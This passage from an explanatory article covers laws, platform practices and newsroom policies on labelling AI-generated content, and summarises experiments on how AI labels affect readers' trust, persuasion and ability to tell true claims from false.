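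India's rules cover synthetic audio and visual content that looks or sounds real, but not plain text or routine editing. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of an image, but the government dropped that figure and requires only that the label be prominent. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer.

California's AI Transparency Act places a duty on providers similar to the EU's, except that it does not apply to text. Unlike Article 50, it will also require large platforms to check uploads for provenance data and let users see it, starting in January 2027. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones will have to offer an option to record that a picture came from a real device.

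New York's law covers only advertisements that contain a "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure who appears human but is not a recognisable real person. It applies only if whoever made the advertisement knows about the AI performer, and it exempts audio advertisements and media that carry advertisements. Of the American rules discussed here, only this one requires someone to tell the audience directly.

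### From the file to the screen

Many companies record provenance with Content Credentials, a format based on an open standard called C2PA. The AI tool, camera or editing program attaches a signed record to the file, showing what made it and what was changed. The record contains a digital fingerprint of the content, so software can detect whether someone has altered the picture without updating the record. A platform can read the record and show a label. The record certifies only where the file came from, so a genuine photograph with a false caption can have valid credentials.

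Platforms also rely on users to disclose AI content. In 2024 YouTube started requiring creators to declare realistic AI content, and TikTok, which already required this, also started reading Content Credentials. Meta labels some posts when it detects industry-standard signals or when users declare AI use. Later in 2024 it moved the label for pictures that were only edited with AI into a menu, where few people are likely to see it.

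Viewers see a label only if the tool adds a mark, the mark survives editing and uploading, and the platform checks for it and displays the label. A screenshot removes metadata, and so do many programs that compress or convert files. Watermarks survive many of these changes, but a detector usually recognises only the watermarks it was built for, so one company's tool may find nothing in a picture from another company's generator. Someone who wants to deceive can also choose a generator that adds no mark.

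Even fairly small losses add up. Suppose that 90% of AI pictures get a mark, 70% of the marks survive until upload, the platform reads 80% of the survivors, and it shows a visible label for 60% of those it reads. The share of AI pictures with a visible label is then

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30

so 70% would appear without one, although every step works more often than not.

These numbers are invented, but an audit produced a similar result. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-made images and videos it had posted on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In the same month, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms with its Content Credentials in place. Only YouTube gave users any indication that the video was not real, and it did so in the description. A test of one video is weak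 evidence of how often each platform fails, but it does show that the later steps can fail even when the AI company has attached the credentials.

Both tests took place before the European and Californian duties began, so new tests could give better results. Article 50 mainly improves the first step, because it requires AI companies to add the marks but does not oblige platforms to display them. The guidelines only "strongly encourage" platforms to preserve marks and labels. The separate Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society, and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do it. China, India and California go further by giving platforms duties of their own.

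Partial labelling may also lead viewers to take unlabelled pictures for real ones. If platforms label only 30% of AI pictures, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 20 of every 100 pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels six of them. Of the 94 unlabelled pictures, 14 are AI-made, so a missing label lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 20% to about 15%.

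### Amazon's rule for authors

Authors who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, must tell Amazon if AI generated the text, images or translation, even if they edited the result heavily afterwards. They do not have to report AI that only helped them think of ideas or edit or improve their own writing. Amazon does not pass these disclosures on to readers, and no rule requires authors to tell readers themselves.

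Amazon's disclosure rule depends on whether a person or a chatbot wrote the first draft. A novelist who rewrites every sentence of a chatbot's draft has to report it, but one who has a chatbot polish every sentence of a human draft does not. A detector could well flag the second book and not the first. Amazon also has to rely on the author's word about who wrote the first draft.

Private reporting of AI use lets Amazon watch for surges in AI books, and authors who lie to the company risk losing their accounts. Authors may also answer more honestly if their answers do not put off buyers. But this does not help shoppers, who never see the answers. Amazon does label audiobooks narrated by its own synthetic "Virtual Voice", so it can evidently show such information on a product page easily.

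European law would not change this for fiction, but it would require a label on a self-published, AI-generated book about climate change that no competent person had reviewed, which is one of the guidelines' examples. The author would have to add the label, because a shop that only distributes the book is not a deployer.

### Three newsroom norms

In most places, publishers can legally run an edited AI article without a label, so what readers are told depends largely on each publisher's own policy. Many American newspapers have no policy. Publishers that have one tend to take one of three approaches.

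Some newsrooms, including Crikey, forbid AI text outright. The New York Times forbids outside contributors even to use generative AI to rephrase their work. The best argument for a ban is that if a newspaper never publishes AI prose, readers know without a label that a person wrote the article. Under any other rule, they have to wonder whether an unlabelled article fell just below the threshold for disclosure. But a ban can only reassure readers if it is enforced, because one exposed article gives them reason to doubt all the others.

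Another approach is to require disclosure when AI has made a substantial contribution. The note the Financial Times put on Ricardo Hausmann's article is an example of such a disclosure. The argument for this norm is that it tells readers something they cannot find out for themselves and lets them decide how much it matters. Some will not mind that a model condensed a professor's draft, while others will stop reading. However, "substantial" has no agreed meaning. A newspaper can reduce the problem by describing the use ("AI shortened this article from the author's draft") instead of applying a general label.

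The most permissive norm requires disclosure only where readers would otherwise feel misled. The argument for it is that disclosure exists to correct false beliefs, so it is needed where people hold one that matters to them. Readers don't imagine a reporter compiling an unsigned table of football results, but they do assume that the writer of an essay about a parent's death has lost a parent. This norm also covers deceptions that a rule about the quantity of AI text would miss, such as a short product review attributed to an invented camper. The EU's test for deepfakes is similar because it also depends on what the audience expects.

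Publishers usually decide for themselves what would mislead their readers, and they benefit from deciding that nothing would. If news readers assume a human author unless told otherwise, as people did with Zhu and Molnar's emails, almost any undisclosed AI article leaves them with a false belief. The norm against misleading readers would then be far stricter than the editors who favour it suppose. A norm based on readers' feelings is hard to defend without asking readers. Editors could show an article to a few hundred subscribers, ask how they think it was written, and then ask whether the truth bothers them.

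### Three imagined cases

Three invented examples show how far the rules diverge. The table shows whether someone would have to tell the audience about the AI.

| Item | European Union | China, if online | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted article on a city budget, checked by an editor | No | Yes | No |
| Radio news in a presenter's cloned voice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advertisement with an AI model in a real dress | Yes | Yes | Yes |

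In the EU, a newspaper that publishes a chatbot-drafted article on the city budget must label it, because the subject is a matter of public interest. The article is exempt if an editor checks the figures against the council's documents and has the power to reject the piece, and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. Correcting the punctuation is not enough, and the article also needs a label if a colleague has a chatbot rewrite half of it after the editor's review. In every case the chatbot's maker must watermark the text, though the mark may not survive editing. Newsrooms' own rules vary. A newspaper that bans AI-written articles could not publish this one, while one that discloses substantial AI use would add a note. A newspaper whose rule is to avoid misleading readers might examine the byline, since a reporter's name on a chatbot's draft suggests work that the reporter did not do.

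Suppose a station clones its breakfast presenter's voice, with her consent and for a fee, to read the news when she is off duty. This closely matches the example of cloned podcast presenters in the EU guidelines. The station must tell listeners aloud at the beginning and should repeat the notice after the advertisements. It must do so even if an editor approved every word, because the editor's exception covers only text. The presenter's consent doesn't remove the duty either, though other laws may require her consent. The same script would therefore need a label when the clone reads it on air but not when the station publishes it as text on its website. This difference follows from the purpose of the deepfake rule, since listeners believe they are hearing a particular person. The station would also have to disclose the clone in Australia, but New York's law on synthetic performers would not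 apply to a news bulletin.

The fashion photograph shows an invented woman wearing a real dress. Under the guidelines, a realistic image of an invented person can count as a deepfake if it falsely suggests that a real person was involved, so the EU would probably require a label. The case for a label is even stronger if the AI makes the fabric hang better than it does in the shop. The brand would probably not need a label if it had photographed a real model in the dress and used AI only for the beach behind her. It is unlikely to qualify for the lighter rules on creative work, because the picture is plainly meant to sell the dress.

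Who has to add the label is less certain. The duty falls on the brand, as the deployer, if it decided to use an AI model, but on the agency if the brand only ordered a campaign and the agency made that choice. A magazine that prints the finished advertisement has no duty under Article 50, or under New York's law, which applies to whoever produced or created the advertisement. If the magazine generated the same picture for its own fashion pages, New York's law would not apply, because the picture would not be an advertisement. In Europe, the magazine would be the deployer and would have to disclose the AI, but it could argue that a fashion spread is evidently creative, which might allow it to do so only in the credits beside the picture.

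## What labels do to trust

In experiments, AI labels have often lowered trust in the publisher and done little to help readers tell true claims from false ones. Audiences still ask for labels, and laws and newsroom policies on disclosure are based on the assumption that telling people about AI protects their trust.

### What audiences say they want

In June and July 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, found that people were less comfortable with news the more of the work AI did:

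| Who makes the news | Share of people comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 12% |
| Mostly AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Mostly a human, with some help from AI | 43% |
| A human alone | 62% |

Some of the discomfort is probably with the news in general, since 38% did not say they were comfortable even with news made entirely by humans. The task also matters. While 55% were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar, only 19% were comfortable with an artificial presenter or author, like the one CADA gave its listeners in Sydney.

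People expected AI to benefit publishers more than audiences. More people thought it would make news cheaper to produce than thought the opposite, by 39 points, and more thought it would make news less trustworthy than more trustworthy, by 19 points. Only a third believed that editors always or often check AI output before publishing it. That figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it.

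Although 77% of respondents used news every day, only 19% said they saw an AI label daily. The share ranged from 6% in the UK to 33% in Japan. These figures may be too high. In the United States, 16% reported seeing a label every day, yet in the audit of American newspapers, hardly any of the articles flagged for AI use disclosed it. Some people may have been thinking of labels on social media. About 15% said they often or always suspected AI in unlabeled news.

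### Less trust in the outlet, the same opinion of the article

Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested labels on news articles that AI had actually written. A start-up called HeyWire AI supplied three articles, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries, and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the then president's son. Each of 1,483 American adults read one article, attributed to an invented outlet called "Intelligent Press". Some saw a notice above the article disclosing that the outlet had used AI to generate it. Some participants, both with and without the notice, saw a list of the news reports on which the AI had based the article.

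Trust in the outlet averaged 5.9 out of 10 without the disclosure notice and 5.5 with it, a drop of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness hardly changed.

*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,641 participants read news, health, travel or humour pieces. Humans wrote all of them, but each was credited to a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. The credit made no difference to how original, trustworthy or well presented participants found the text. When they thought AI was involved, though, they considered the creator less qualified, assumed less effort had gone into the work, and were less satisfied with it.

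Labels on the CDC's health posts had almost the opposite effect, slightly lowering the credibility of the posts but leaving trust in the agency unchanged. One likely reason is that Americans already had an opinion of the CDC, whereas they knew Intelligent Press only from one article and a notice about AI. A label may therefore reduce trust in an unfamiliar outlet more than in an established one, though neither experiment tested this.

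The loss of trust in Toff and Simon's experiment came mostly from people who already trusted the news and from those who did well on a four-question quiz about how journalists work. This is a problem for newspapers, because their subscribers presumably trust the news more than most people do. The researchers had thought that people who distrust journalists might prefer a machine, but the AI label did not raise their trust. People who distrust all news also have little trust to lose, which may partly explain why the label lowered trust less among them.

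The notice lowered trust mainly when no list of sources followed the article. The list may have reassured readers because they could check the reporting. It may also have made an unknown outlet seem as reputable as better-known ones, in which case an established newspaper would gain less from it.

The true penalty could be somewhat larger than 0.4 points, because some participants who saw no notice may have suspected AI and trusted the article less as a result. Of those in this group who left a comment, 18.6% mentioned AI. Toff and Simon suggest that people who regularly take online surveys already have AI in mind, and the name "Intelligent Press" may also have hinted at it.

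More than 80% of participants wanted news organisations to tell them when they use AI, and most of those wanted a note explaining how it was used. One participant, asked what kind of disclosure they would like, replied, "or they could just not do this". Toff and Simon call it a paradox that audiences demand this information and then trust the outlet less for providing it. This is less paradoxical if people want labels so they can discount what AI has written, much as some shoppers read ingredient lists to avoid a particular ingredient.

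### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

A 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi suggests that readers often misunderstand the label. According to the summary in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers taking the label to mean that AI had produced everything without human supervision.

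An honest label can leave readers with a false belief. If an editor has AI shorten a reporter's story and labels it "AI-generated", many readers will conclude that there was no reporter. Participants in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* interpreted "AI-generated" and "with AI assistance" in five main ways, which differed in when they thought the person had handed the work to the machine.

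Some creators don't disclose their use of AI because they expect viewers to misunderstand the label. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) describes an interview with someone who makes finance posts for Instagram and had used AI to adapt magazine images to a layout. The creator had not disclosed these edits, considered them minor, and worried that viewers would think the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

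Altay and Gilardi's participants, who saw headlines, rated the content itself lower, but Toff and Simon's, who read articles, did not. This may be partly because a headline gives readers little to judge except the label, while an article also offers facts and quotations. But format cannot be the whole explanation, because a notice below a full article about universal basic income also made readers rate the article as less accurate.

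### One line or a paragraph

If readers overestimate how much AI was used, a fuller explanation should help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, from January 2026, tested this with 40 people recruited around a research institute's campus. The researchers had ChatGPT lightly edit or largely rewrite six news stories, three about politics and three about lifestyle. Participants read three sets of four articles, with each set presented as coming from a single fictional outlet.

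The first set of articles had no labels. In the other two, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, stated that humans had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source, and they believed the tokens were limited. After each set, they said whether they would subscribe.

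Six people had missed or ignored the label in at least one set, although the researchers had told everyone to read it. The results cover the remaining 34:

| Average result | No label | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
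| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The disclosure paragraph caused a statistically significant drop in trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, where readers might have been expected to mind more. The overall drop in subscriptions was borderline significant (p = 0.059). It was clearer for sets of articles written largely by AI. Judging from the percentages, only four of the 18 people who read the paragraph with those sets would have subscribed.

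Readers who saw the paragraph-long disclosure may have reacted to learning that AI had done more, rather than to the disclosure's length. For lightly edited articles, the one-line disclosure mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the paragraph said AI had helped with structure, language and fact-checking suggestions. The result also calls for caution because the groups were small, with 16 people seeing the line and 18 seeing the paragraph.

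The rise in source-checking may only partly reflect what supporters of disclosure hope for, which is readers verifying what they read. In interviews, 22 participants said they had checked a source out of interest or curiosity about the topic, and 19 mentioned trust. Everyone read the unlabelled set first, and eight people said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article, so some of the increase may come from the order.

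Despite these results, 22 participants preferred the paragraph and 11 preferred the single line. People who liked the paragraph thought it made the outlet look open about its methods, but it apparently did not make them more willing to subscribe.

### Persuasion

Some supporters of labels hope that they will also make AI propaganda less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this in July 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about its source. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

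The message raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no detectable difference. Support rose an estimated 0.11 points more with the label than without one, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed only about 18% of the message's effect (1.73 ÷ 9.74). The label also didn't change how accurate people found the message or whether they intended to share it. Inattention doesn't explain this, because 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

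The study's design may have favoured this result. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description, and the researchers chose policies that few people held firm views on. The messages also relied on evidence and argument, which readers can assess without knowing the author. Gallegos and colleagues think a label might matter more for an emotional appeal or a personal story. Older participants, however, responded about three points less to a message credited to AI than to one credited to a human.

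A label shouldn't necessarily weaken a good argument. If the evidence for paying student athletes is sound, readers have no reason to reject it because a model assembled it. The result is a problem mainly for anyone who expects labels to protect people from misleading arguments, since a label that doesn't reduce the influence of a sound message may not reduce the influence of a deceptive one either.

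### True and false claims

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) looked at true and false messages separately. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, half based on a scientific fact-checking site's articles and half on rumours the site had debunked. Randomly chosen posts carried a red notice reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

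The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by 0.71. The table gives the estimates from the paper's statistical model as differences from a true post with the notice:

| | No notice | AI notice |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

When there was no label, participants rated true posts 0.84 points more credible than false ones. The label removed their ability to tell the two apart, and they rated false posts slightly more credible, by a margin within chance.

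Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of AI as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, and as cold, which makes careful explanations less credible. They did not test this. The word "detected" may also have mattered, because it implies that someone had examined the post, and readers could have assumed it had passed a check. The red notice may instead have distracted readers from the content, leaving both true and false posts with middling ratings. The researchers had picked true posts that people found credible and false ones that they didn't, so both had room to move towards the middle.

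This result comes from one experiment with eight posts, and Lin and Zhang know of no earlier study with the same pattern. They think it may be partly due to more favourable attitudes to AI in China. By contrast, Toff and Simon describe an American study by Longoni and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject headlines written by AI, whether true or false.

These results differ less than they seem to. An AI label is about where a text came from, and readers have to guess what that implies about its truth. Some assume that machines make things up, others that machines are neutral, and many judge the text as they would have anyway. Strictly, a label should multiply the odds that a claim is false by

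P(label | false) / P(label | true)

that is, by how much more often false claims carry the label than true ones do. In Lin and Zhang's experiment this ratio was 1, because chance assigned the notices. An ideal reader would have ignored them.

Outside the laboratory the ratio can be well above 1. In the newspaper audit, articles flagged as AI contained false claims far more often than human ones, so labeling all of them would have given readers a useful warning. But most of their publishers had disclosed nothing, and an outlet that labels its AI articles may also be careful to check them. Readers cannot tell from the label alone whether an outlet has done so.

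### Content without a label

Once people get used to labels, they may take a missing one as a sign that content is authentic. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which LeeYouk summarises. As intended, labels on AI images made participants less likely to believe the false claims those images illustrated. But they also made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

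Better detection would not prevent this, because participants who trusted the human-made images were right about where the images came from. Their mistake was believing the accompanying claim.

In a real feed, viewers can also be wrong about the picture, because platforms leave many AI images unlabelled. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The platforms labelled 61% of test uploads with standard provenance marks, but only 33% of a sample of deepfakes identified by experts.

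There is less evidence of this effect for text. In the Airbnb experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people trusted profiles that seemed human about as much with labels as without them. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of people who had seen no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Being asked may have prompted some of that doubt. Most people in the 2025 survey also saw labels too rarely to infer much from their absence, but that could change as the new disclosure laws take effect.

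### Wording, detail and timing

The simplest advice on wording, which follows from Altay and Gilardi's explanation, is to state what the AI did and what people did. This makes a label more accurate, but it may not protect the publisher's reputation. Describing the CDC's posts as "edited" instead of "generated" by AI made no detectable difference, and Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when a disclosure mentioned human review.

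Giving a reason for using AI can help. In a study by Li and Lu that LeeYouk describes, people reacted better to an AI-generated news image when the outlet said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave a plain disclaimer. They still trusted the outlet less than when it used a photograph.

A platform that wants to slow the spread of falsehoods needs a different kind of label. Wittenberg and colleagues, also in LeeYouk's review, compared labels about how content was made with warnings that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that only disclosed AI origin had little effect on people's intention to engage with them. Lin and Zhang propose, but have not tested, adding a warning that nobody has independently verified the information. If platforms put that warning on every AI post, it would separate true posts from false ones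 no better than the red notice did. To apply it selectively, platforms would need someone to check the claims, which is much harder than detecting AI.

The studies conflict most over how much detail a label should give. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* recommends short labels, whereas Toff and Simon's results favour adding a list of sources. Readers can use such a list to check the story, but they have to take the outlet's word if the label only describes editorial procedure. An experiment could settle the matter by comparing versions of the same article with a procedural note, a source list, both or neither.

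A short label that opens into a longer one is an obvious compromise. Fifteen participants in the January study proposed something like it, but the researchers did not test it. LeeYouk's prototype goes further by letting viewers inspect a picture's source images, prompts and altered regions. Fifteen viewers tried it on posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Many found the records useful, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. That seems right, because an AI image of an air strike is not evidence that the strike happened, even when the image is well documented.

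None of these experiments compared disclosing AI use at different times. The case for disclosing it at the start rests on the exposure studies, in which trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use. Readers may also overlook a notice at the top, and some participants in the January study compared the long version to the cookie notices that people accept without reading. If AI labels become that familiar, they may reduce trust less than they did in these experiments because readers will no longer notice them.
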